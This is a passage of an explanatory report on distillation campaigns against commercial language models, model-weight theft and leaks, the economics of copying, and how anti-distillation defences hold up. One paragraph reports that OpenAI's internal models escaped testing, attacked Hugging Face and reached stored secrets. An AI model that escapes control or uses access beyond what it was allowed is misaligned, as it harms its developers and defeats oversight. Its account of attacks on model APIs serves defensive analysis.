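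Lambert's judgement about DeepSeek needs updating, because Anthropic later attributed 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks to the company, about 80 times the February figure. But by then DeepSeek was allegedly passing some customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic's total doesn't show how many of the replies DeepSeek kept for training.

This is a general problem with counting exchanges, because they can serve very different purposes:

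- An exchange might contain a long solution to a hard programming problem, which could be a valuable training example.
- It might contain only a grade for an answer that the copier's own model wrote. A single grade is a few tokens long, but millions of them could guide a reinforcement-learning run.
- It might tidy up data that the copier already has. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its 3 million or so exchanges over one ten-day period to clean text it had distilled earlier.
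- It might have nothing to do with training. The agencies say that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for ordinary software development.

Agentic work makes the counts even harder to interpret. A model fixing a program may read a file, change it, run a test and read the result, and each step can require a separate request. If an average job took 50 requests, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would represent 260,000 jobs. Each new request usually repeats much of the earlier conversation, so token counts can also greatly overstate the amount of new material.

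If the exchanges were as long as Lambert assumes, Alibaba's 151 million would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set. Alibaba probably would not want to fine-tune a model on all of that. It seems more likely that many exchanges were short or repetitive, or that Alibaba planned to keep only the best.

A small campaign can also be more useful than its size suggests. The s1 student improved a lot with only 1,000 examples, so a company with a specific weakness might learn much from 150,000 well-chosen exchanges. Lambert points out that distillation can produce large gains in an ability for which a company hasn't yet built its own training process.

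Anthropic argues that the effect is large. In February, it said that these companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September, it added that its own research had found significant gains in agentic work, programming and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. This fits the published experiments, but Moonshot and Alibaba already train strong models, which would have less to learn than most of the student models in those experiments.

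Lambert doubts that copying is crucial, mainly because a model has to generate its own attempts in large-scale reinforcement learning, and another company's outputs can't replace them. Based on Chinese companies' published research, Lambert thinks they are very good at this kind of training. Developers could still use Claude to write problems or grade answers, but they would have to do most of the work themselves.

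The closest thing to an independent measurement is the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP gives approximate values read from a chart:

| Date | American lead, in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 |
| January 2025 | about 3 |
| November 2025 | about 9 |

China did most of its catching up before January 2025, and nearly all the copying that the agencies describe in detail came later. The American lead grew during 2025, even though DeepSeek and Moonshot were allegedly running large campaigns for much of that year. If distillation were the main force behind Chinese progress, we might expect China to have gained more ground during the campaigns than before them.

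But the pattern doesn't settle the question. The agencies date the campaigns to "at least" late 2024, so there may have been earlier copying that they haven't detected or disclosed. American companies also improved quickly in 2025, and without copying, their lead might have grown even more. A later comparison fits the agencies' account better. In it, Claude Fable 5 scores 163 and Kimi K3, which Moonshot allegedly trained on Fable's outputs, scores 158. Ordinary engineering progress could have produced the same result, though. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese companies have made real engineering gains, and that these can't be separated from the effects of distillation using benchmark scores.

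The public evidence therefore doesn't support the phrase "critical core", but it doesn't support calling the copying useless either. If Anthropic's counts are even roughly right, Alibaba kept up a very large operation for months and moved to new accounts when Anthropic banned the old ones, so it presumably thought the answers were worth the trouble. The answers may have been most useful for agentic programming, which many of the campaigns focused on and where Lambert considered Claude unusually strong in early 2026.

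Measuring the effect of the copied data more reliably would require training the same model twice, with and without that data, and comparing the results. Only the accused companies have both the data and the models, and they have little reason to publish such a test.

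## Leaks and security assessments of model weights

Someone who copies a closed model's weight files gets the original without having to collect its outputs and train an imitation. Nobody is publicly known to have recovered all of a production language model's weights by querying its API, and the authorised attack on OpenAI's models in 2023 recovered only their last layers. The complete models that have leaked so far did so through a breach or through people who already had the files.

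### Why serving customers makes weights harder to guard

A model that only its developers use can sit on a few machines with no internet connection, but a commercial model has to serve customers at all hours. Each group of chips that runs it needs a full copy of the weights, and a popular model needs many such groups, often in a cloud partner's data centres. Some of the staff who maintain these systems need access to the weights or to the machines that hold them.

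*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists five settings in which a company may have to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public API, and sites where another organisation runs the model. An API limits how far a company can isolate its model, because customers expect to reach the model online at any time.

Selling access also makes a model's weights a more obvious target than those of a secret model, because anyone with an account can test how good the model is. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, and an estimate that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would pay only the running cost. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but RAND considers this harder to protect than the weights, and says an attacker who has the weights might be able to infer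 it.

The size of weight files can make theft easier to detect. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, as much as roughly 700 million pages of plain text. A transfer that large from a machine that normally sends out short answers should be noticeable. A company can also let most of its staff run and test a model without giving them read access to the weights, since this work rarely requires a copy of the file.

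### Three models that leaked

NovelAI, which sells an online service for writing stories and generating images, launched its image generator on 3 October 2022 and suffered a breach three days later. In a takedown notice in GitHub's public archive, NovelAI's owner complained that a user was distributing its model and development code for the second time, along with software from its backend. Another notice, quoted in a post titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, refers to leaked checkpoint files, which hold a model's weights.

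In February 2023, Meta offered the LLaMA weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted the files online for anyone to download. The leak didn't require a breach, and afterward Meta could no longer control who had the model by choosing which applications to approve.

A model from Mistral, a French AI company, leaked in a similar way. In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted files called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mensch said the files contained an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's openly available Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning it stored the weights less precisely to save space. It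 also carried a watermark, which can help a company recognise its own file.

The model was old and compressed but still useful. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that, in most early user tests, the model did at least as well as Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time. On one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. Mensch seems to have taken the leak calmly, and left a comment on the files suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

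### The Google engineer who took something else

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets concerned computing infrastructure rather than model weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. During the same period, Ding was in talks to join one Chinese technology company and was founding another. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

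Nobody could have run a Google model from these documents, though they might have helped someone build the kind of data centre that a large model needs. They were also much easier to move than weights, since two thousand pages of text take up only a few megabytes. Copying them wouldn't produce the huge transfer that might expose someone stealing weights.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He then sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied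 to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the government is appealing against the espionage ruling and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

The case is good evidence that an employee can take valuable secrets from a company with a large security team. It is weaker evidence about model weights, which a company can keep in fewer places and guard more closely than its engineers' documents.

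### No confirmed theft from a frontier developer

None of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. The leaks reported in 2026 exposed other information. Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026) reports that a data leak in March revealed that Anthropic was testing an unreleased model. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a packaging error that exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on top of the model. A security expert quoted by Claw Times called that leak "more embarrassing than detrimental" because it didn't expose the weights.

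The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public. A government that stole a model to use in secret would have no reason to post it online, so most known cases will be ones in which somebody wanted to share the files. A company might also not know that its model had been copied, since the original would still be there.

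### RAND's grades of attacker

With so few known cases, RAND relied mainly on expert judgement. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They compiled 38 ways an attacker might get hold of weights, ranging from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. They found evidence that attackers had already used most of these methods against real targets. The list also includes parameter extraction and distillation, but the experts agreed that they were very unsure how feasible AI-specific attacks were.

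The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. RAND combined their answers into rough averages. Eight methods were rated probably infeasible for the three weakest grades but feasible for the strongest attackers, so a company that thinks only about criminals could overlook them.

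A company with a low score may still be at risk, because it may face many attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 succeeded.

RAND defined five security levels, each meant to stop one grade of attacker. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
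|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Restricted access, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Very limited access, software that makes weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
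| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 is mostly how much a government wants the model. RAND describes the attackers SL4 is meant to stop as able to carry out more than 100 operations a year, while SL5 is for the handful of operations that the most capable countries treat as priorities.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". A company could keep its spare copies on an isolated network, but the copies that serve customers have to exchange data with outside networks. RAND therefore called for new hardware that could run a model while letting out almost nothing except its answers. It also found wide support for confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while using it, but the technology was not yet ready for this purpose.

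The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company needed to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer. Some experts thought that limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights would be very effective and cause little trouble for customers, while others thought the opposite.

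The scores are best read as informed opinion about attackers in 2024. RAND didn't test any company's defences or grade individual developers. Many of the experts worked for the companies whose security they were discussing, so they probably knew the practical problems better than anyone, but they also had reasons to resist measures that would slow their work. RAND thought its assessment was more likely to understate the threat than to overstate it, partly because there must be methods of attack the experts didn't know about.

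### What developers have promised

By 2024, several developers had published safety frameworks that called for stronger security for more dangerous models. RAND found that these frameworks had not yet set out concrete security plans, and offered its security levels as a blueprint. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it was using more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls included limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. That goal is closest to RAND's SL3, and far short of SL5. This is the company's own description, and a list of controls can't show how well they would work against a determined attacker.

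An incident in July 2026 illustrates how security can fail. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own AI models had carried it out. The models had escaped from internal testing. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

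Stored secrets are usually passwords and access keys, so this doesn't mean the models reached any weights. But it suggests a developer has to guard against its own AI agents as well as outside hackers and dishonest employees. RAND's 2024 definitions of attackers describe people and organisations, but an agent that works inside a company's network starts with some of the access that makes human insiders dangerous.

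Even perfect protection for the weights would leave a company's methods exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for RAND, argues that know-how is harder to protect because it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An employee can give away an important technique in a conference talk without copying any files. The report suggests that a company might reasonably set different security levels for its weights and its know-how, depending on which it thinks attackers are more likely to target.

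### Weight theft compared with imitation

A competitor that wants a product could try to steal the weights or train on the model's answers. The two approaches differ in what the competitor gets and in how long it stays useful:

| | Weight theft | Imitation through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The original model, including its faults | A different model with some of the same abilities |
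| Difficulty | Getting past the guards is hard, but no training is needed | Getting answers is easy, but the copier needs a good base model and has to train it |
| Legal exposure | Possible prison for stealing trade secrets | Usually a breach of the provider's terms, with other liability less clear |
| After a new release | The thief has to steal again | The copier can start querying the new model |

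Stealing a model's weights gives a competitor much more than imitating the model through its API, including abilities an imitator would not have thought to ask about. The thief also gets everything the API hides, including the full probabilities for every token and the complete reasoning traces, and could use these to train a smaller, cheaper model much more effectively than an ordinary customer could. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

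For most companies, though, imitation is the more realistic option. A company that sells models may have no one who can break into a well-guarded data centre, but it already employs people who can collect data and train on it. Selling a stolen model is also risky. Finlayson and colleagues showed that a model's outputs can serve as a signature, so the owner might recognise the model and sue the seller. In the United States, each count of trade-secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison, although Ding's sentence was far shorter. An imitation has its own weights, so its maker can more plausibly say that it came from ordinary training.

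A state intelligence agency would weigh these things differently, because it may have the skills to steal weights, has little to fear from a foreign court, and may not need to show the model to anyone. It might also want a capability that the API refuses to provide. Imitation would copy that capability poorly, but someone with the weights could often restore it.

Stolen weights and imitation models both lose value as better models appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued, training an equally good model two years after a theft would take an eighth of the computing power. The thief might get further use from the weights by training them more, but would need another break-in to obtain the next version. An imitator can keep up more easily by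 switching its queries to the new model, as happened with much of the MiniMax traffic.

### Whether an API is safer than handing over the files

Arguably, though, APIs reduce weight theft, because without one a company must give customers the model's files for them to use it. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both support this. In each case, the developer had given the weights to outsiders, one of whom apparently passed them on. An API customer's employee could not have done this, because the customer would never have had a copy.

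This protection is limited. NovelAI ran its models as an online service, and its weights still leaked. An API also looks much less safe than keeping a model for internal use, because a company could then run the model on fewer machines, give fewer people access and do without a connection to the public internet. But a company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on training usually needs customers, so most commercial developers realistically have to choose between hosting the model and distributing it.

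Hosting a model is better for keeping its weights secret than distributing them. The company can improve its security after a hosted model goes on sale, but it can't recall files it has already sent out. Distribution wouldn't protect the company against imitation either, since a customer with the weights could generate unlimited training data without the company seeing the queries.

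## Costs, motives and the change in threat models

Stealing weights takes a break-in or a dishonest insider, but anyone with money can buy answers from an API. Whether a company uses those answers to copy a rival's model depends mostly on what it stands to gain. In 2016, a customer who copied a credit-scoring model stood to gain little more than cheaper predictions. A company that copies some of a leading language model's abilities can now sell a product built on them around the world.

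### When copying pays

Copying pays when the value of the copy exceeds the combined cost of the queries, the training and the expected penalty:

V > C + T + pL

V is the copier's gain over its next-best plan, which is usually to develop the same abilities itself. It includes extra sales, research the copier no longer has to do, and time saved. C is what the copier pays for the teacher's answers, and T is the cost of using them to build a better model, including staff and computing power. The expected penalty is the probability p of getting caught and punished, multiplied by the resulting loss L, which might come from a lawsuit, sanctions or customers leaving. A 10% chance of losing $50 million adds $5 million to the expected cost.

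An API keeps C low. Providers charge by the token and set their prices for uses like writing code or summarising documents. They can't charge more for answers that will go into a rival's training set, because they usually can't tell which ones will. The copier can also start with a small purchase and stop at any time.

The market makes V large. The research firm Rhodium Group put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $40 billion and Anthropic's at $65 billion, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). One percent of Anthropic's revenue would be $650 million a year. An API lets an attacker copy a model without stealing its files, and the prospect of paying customers gives the attacker a reason to treat copying as an investment.

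### What 13 million answers might cost

The 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax give a rough idea of C. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long, the total would be 26 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price of output from Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's *Pricing*, they would cost about $390,000. Both the length and the price are assumptions, since Anthropic hasn't said how long the answers were or what MiniMax paid.

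The result changes a lot with either assumption. Nathan Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so the table includes those lengths too:

| Price per million output tokens | 2,000 tokens per answer | 10,000 tokens | 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.50 (Sonnet 4, with the discount for non-urgent work) | $195,000 | $975,000 | $2.4 million |
| $15 (Sonnet 4) | $390,000 | $1.95 million | $4.9 million |
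| $40 (Fable 5.2) | $1.04 million | $5.2 million | $13 million |
| $75 (Opus 4.1) | $1.95 million | $9.75 million | $24.4 million |

The price in the Fable row comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That model came out long after the MiniMax campaign, so the row shows what a similar collection would cost now.

These figures leave out the cost of the text that the copier sends. In agentic work, each request can repeat a long conversation. If the average request contained 20,000 tokens, Sonnet 4's input price of $3 per million tokens would add $780,000, twice the cost of the output in the original example. Anthropic charges a tenth as much for input that its servers have recently stored, so a careful customer could avoid most of this added cost.

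The example also leaves out the cost of discarded data. Muennighoff and colleagues kept only 1,000 of the 59,000 reasoning traces they collected, and a company may throw away entire batches that make its model worse. Staff are another large expense. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that R&D staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing several frontier models. The copier also has to pay for training the student model.

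Even so, the answers look cheap compared with what AI companies spend. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on computing power for research and development in the year to September 2025. The original estimate of $390,000 is about 0.3% of that, and the most expensive case in the table is about 17%. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would have cost about $4.5 million under the original example's assumptions.

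CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from an American think tank, argues that the companies behind the campaigns are technically skilled and face fierce competition, so copying would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't worthwhile. This argument would be stronger if the answers cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At a few million or less, a large company might reasonably buy them even if it thought they would probably be of little use. The scale of the campaigns therefore shows that the companies thought copying was worth trying, but not that it was essential to them.

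### What a copier can save

Building a leading model costs far more than buying answers from one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on the initial training of GPT-4.5, released in 2025. That is a small part of what it costs to keep developing leading models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though this also covers serving customers.

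Much of a leading company's research budget goes into finding out what works. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A follower may be able to skip many of those experiments, because it can see which abilities are possible and train on examples of them.

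If followers really save money this way, they should spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs. Denain and Wu tested this with figures that MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) disclosed when they went public in January 2026:

| Company | Computing power for R&D | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
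| Zhipu, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Zhipu looks much more like OpenAI. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% if its video generator is excluded. Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive. Companies can also learn from published papers, rumours and rivals' products, so a high share wouldn't show that a company had copied anyone's outputs.

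Copying may also give Chinese companies computing power and training data that are hard for them to buy. US export controls limit their access to advanced chips, but when they collect answers from Claude, the computation runs on chips belonging to Anthropic or its cloud partners. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power for anyone, since a research cluster requires a large financial commitment while API customers pay only for what they use. CNAS adds that China has fewer companies that sell expert-written training data, which may make answers from American models more valuable there.

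Nobody has reliably estimated how much copying saves in total. Anthropic says it lets competitors acquire abilities at "a fraction of the cost", and the US agencies also describe lower costs and shorter development times, but neither gives an amount.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known cost figure in this debate is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called it "misleading" because it left out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation".

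DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of processor time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This isn't the full cost of creating V3, because, as DeepSeek's technical report says, it excludes earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek spent the same share of its computing budget on final training runs as the three companies in the table, that whole budget would have been between $25 million and $58 million, before salaries. This is only a rough guide, because DeepSeek's actual share isn't public.

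The agencies' objection is harder to assess because "true cost" could mean two things. One is what DeepSeek paid for other companies' answers, which was probably a small amount. At $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 370 billion tokens to double the published figure. The agencies mention "billions of tokens" for all six companies together. Ten billion tokens would cost $150,000 at that price, or $750,000 at the price of Opus 4.1.

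The agencies may instead mean what American companies spent to build models that could write those answers. That sum would be far larger, but a customer's costs don't normally include all of its supplier's development spending. A company that uses GPT-4 to write advertisements doesn't count OpenAI's research in its advertising budget. The larger sum would matter if someone used DeepSeek's figure to argue that any company could have built V3 for $5.6 million without stronger models to learn from. The figure can't support that argument, because it covers only one training run.

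The agencies have not shown how much copied data went into the original V3, and most of the models on their list for DeepSeek came out after it. The cost figure is misleading as the price of catching up with OpenAI, mainly because it excludes DeepSeek's own research, which the agencies don't mention.

### Four kinds of attacker

Different attackers put very different numbers into the cost condition, and some want things that are hard to express in dollars:

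| | Academic | Competitor | Reseller of access | State-backed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Demonstrate a weakness | Sell a better product sooner | Sell cheap access to someone else's model | Gain a useful capability |
| Measure of success | A result that others can check | Performance on tasks that customers pay for | Profit on each token sold | Whether the capability works when needed |
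| Budget | Usually tens to thousands of dollars | Up to the value of the copy, possibly millions | Whatever customers' payments cover | Large, and not limited by profit |
| Persistence | Until publication | Returns for each new model | As long as there is demand | Possibly years |
| Need for secrecy | Low, may ask permission | High, must hide its identity and later the source of its data | Hides from the provider but advertises to customers | Very high |
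| Response to being blocked | Reports it or changes the project | Finds another route or another provider | Replaces the accounts and raises prices if necessary | Tries another method, including weight theft |

The academic column describes researchers like Carlini and colleagues, who asked OpenAI for permission, spent little and deleted their data. Academics can still publish a useful paper if an attack fails, whereas a competitor that buys 26 billion tokens and gets no improvement has wasted its money.

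Competitors are much harder to discourage. The agencies say that Chinese companies automatically switch to other routes when a provider blocks them, and that they check the answers they receive for signs of defensive tampering. Most of the public evidence for this comes from the companies' accusers, but it is the behaviour one would expect if copying was profitable and each block removed only a few accounts.

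Resellers don't need to train a model. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a large market of "transfer stations", which pass customers' requests to American models and sell the answers at 70–90% below the official price. Their customers include students, hobbyists and ordinary programmers. At those discounts, the answers in the $390,000 example would cost between $39,000 and $117,000.

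According to Qian, the resellers make their money in three ways:

- They obtain access cheaply, for example by dividing a flat-rate subscription among several people. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, which found that resellers also abuse free trials and sometimes use stolen credit cards.
- Some secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. In an audit of 17 such services, access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for Google's official API.
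- They may sell records of their customers' conversations, which could include long programming sessions in which a person has checked that the result works. Chinese developers say this happens in at least some cases, but Qian could not verify that it is systematic.

A competitor that buys from a reseller may pay very little but get answers from a different model than the one it ordered. If resellers sell their logs, a competitor could also train on Claude's outputs without sending any requests.

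Bans only partly deter these businesses. Qian reports that account suppliers can set up a replacement service within hours, and CNAS found a reseller that listed the cost of bans among its ordinary operating expenses. That reseller can therefore budget for part of the expected penalty in the cost condition.

Public evidence about state-backed groups that copy models through an API is much scarcer. The agencies say only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the companies' campaigns. CNAS notes that some reseller traffic passes through the networks of state-linked telecom companies, but these also carry much of China's ordinary internet traffic. A government may not need its own campaign if companies in its country are already copying the models. CNAS cites a Chinese military unit that worked with a local company on a system that uses DeepSeek.

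### What changes when the attacker wants a product

A competitor has little use for a faithful replica, partly because its model may be trained on the outputs of several others. The agencies' list for Moonshot has 18 entries from four American companies, and the agencies say that Chinese companies try to take the best abilities of each model. Fidelity measures agreement with a single original, so it is not a useful measure of a model that combines several.

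A copy chosen for accuracy can outperform its teacher on some tasks. Interconnects describes a time when Anthropic's Sonnet model was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes this largely to good distillation from versions of Opus. This would be harder for a competitor without Anthropic's access to Opus, but the competitor could combine other models' answers with its own training.

An academic needs to extract a layer only once, but a competitor has reason to collect answers again after each release, as MiniMax allegedly did within a day, because the new answers may show skills that earlier ones didn't. Answers are also getting cheaper, while the models that produce them cost much more to build. A million tokens of output cost $75 from Opus 4.1 and $20 from the newer Opus 5.5. The cost of the most expensive training run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4, according to Poleg's chart of Epoch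 AI's data in *The price of the frontier*.

A competitor can also profit from copying only part of a model's abilities. Suppose that copying all the useful ones would be worth $100 million to the competitor, and that a campaign costs $10 million including the expected penalty. The competitor makes a profit if it captures more than a tenth of that value. If the provider's defences reduced the value of the copied data by 80%, the data would still be worth $20 million. By contrast, a researcher who wants the exact width of a model gains little if a defence leaves the answer uncertain, even if it fails to hide most of the digits.

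Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut would be just enough to remove the profit in this example if the data's value fell in proportion to its amount, but value probably falls more slowly. The s1 student learned almost as much from 1,000 well-chosen examples as from 59,000, so a copier that loses most of its data might still keep much of the benefit if it can choose what to collect.

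### One defence and several attackers

The framework of Libon and colleagues can be used to test a defence against these attackers. It limits an attacker's total calls (the query budget) and distinct prompts (the data budget), and specifies the interface, including any processing the provider applies to the answers.

Separate budgets for prompts and calls let a test cover attackers that it would miss if it assumed one call per prompt. An attacker with 5,000 prompts and 20,000 calls can ask each question several times and keep the best answers, while one with 20,000 prompts and 5,000 calls has to choose which questions to ask.

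The framework was tried on antidistillation sampling, a defence that Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. It changes the teacher's token probabilities to favour tokens that would make a student learn badly, using a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student. The provider can strengthen the effect, but this also worsens the teacher's answers for honest customers. In the original tests, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%.

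Libon and colleagues repeated the test with the same 5,231 school-level mathematics problems and the same small open models. They tried five strengths, all of which left the teacher at least 70% accurate, and changed only what the attacker could do:

| Attacker assumed | How well the student learned |
|---|---|
| One call per prompt, with no cleaning of the answers | Badly, and at the stronger settings it ended up worse than before training |
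| The same number of calls, with simple cleaning | Better than before training at all five settings |
| At least twice as many calls as prompts, with cleaning | Almost as well as without the defence at the three weakest settings |
| Extra calls, and an API that lets customers begin the model's answer | Almost as well as without the defence at all five settings |

The defence looks strong against the attacker in the first row but nearly useless against the one in the last. The interface matters because the defence works one token at a time, and the model is less likely to go wrong once an answer has a sensible beginning. Some companies let customers write that beginning themselves, but Anthropic has removed this feature from its recent Claude models.

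At the prices and lengths in the MiniMax example, asking all 5,231 questions once would cost about $157, and asking them twice about $314. The extra calls wouldn't cost enough to deter a commercial competitor, so a test that relies on that added cost is weak evidence of whether the defence would stop one.

Libon and colleagues also suggest basing the attacker's minimum query budget on what an honest customer would need. If a defence left every question with a 70% chance of a correct answer, a customer who kept trying would need 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts per question on average. An attacker with 5,231 prompts should therefore get at least 7,500 calls in the test. A stronger defence spoils more answers, so honest customers have reason to send more requests, and an attacker can do the same without standing out. At the stronger settings, an attacker with a budget set this way recovered nearly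 all the lost accuracy.

The case study covers one defence, one small student and one type of problem, so it doesn't show that every defence of this kind would fail. It also kept the number of prompts fixed, although good prompts may be the hardest thing for a real attacker to obtain. The framework leaves out the attacker's training costs because the provider can't control them. That makes sense for testing what a defence does to the data, but someone deciding whether copying is profitable would have to include those costs.

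Libon and colleagues recommend basing the budgets on the cost of the attacker's next-best alternative, such as training a similar model from scratch. A competitor that would otherwise spend hundreds of millions of dollars on development could afford far more queries than any of these tests used.

### Can a copier make money from second place?

One reason to doubt the commercial threat is that a company that only copies will stay behind. It can't start collecting a model's answers until it has access to that model, and then it needs time to train its own. If the leader releases a model in January and the copier needs four months, the copier will release a similar model in May. By then, the leader may have released a better one. If customers always want the best model available, the copy will be worth little.

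Many customers are willing to use something cheaper, though. Fortune (2026) describes Chinese models as competitive with American ones on capability and far cheaper. At one point in mid-July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models, all came from Chinese companies. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, cites reports that European companies including Siemens have been experimenting with Chinese open-weight models.

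Some of these companies have grown very quickly. Zhipu's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, and Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion, according to a Chinese news report on Rhodium's research, 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Investors valued Moonshot at about 50 times its revenue, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. A company that is behind can therefore be worth a lot to its owners, although these figures can't separate growth due to copying from growth due to the companies' own engineering.

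Developers behind the leaders still earn much less. The seven Chinese developers in Rhodium's study had combined annualised revenue of about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic had together. Their gross margins also tend to be lower. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu's was about 26% and MiniMax's about 18%, while Rhodium put Anthropic's at around 65%.

Publishing the weights makes it even harder to profit from a copy, because other companies can sell access to the same model. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, 张's summary of an Epoch AI report, says that 26 competitors were offering Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter within 20 days of its release in August 2026. By then, Zhipu's share of the model's traffic there had fallen from 88% to 22%. Only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

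These low shares reduce what a copier can earn, but they don't protect the company whose model was copied. If 26 companies sell a cheap model that does most of what Claude does, Anthropic may lose customers to all of them, even though the cheap model's developer earns little from each sale.

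## Tests of defences and protections now in use

A provider has to give its customers useful answers, which also make good training data. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a request for the steps of a mathematical proof. A researcher might need those steps for a paper, while a copier might want them to improve a rival model. Leaving some steps out would hurt both of them, and the researcher could switch to a competitor.

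A defence therefore has to exploit some difference between copiers and other customers. Most customers care more about the answer than the working behind it, so a provider can hide the working. Copiers train a model on thousands of answers instead of reading each one, so a provider can change the answers in ways that barely matter to a reader but harm the copier's model or leave a mark in it that the provider can detect later. Copiers also tend to use their accounts in unusual ways, so a provider can try to identify and block them.

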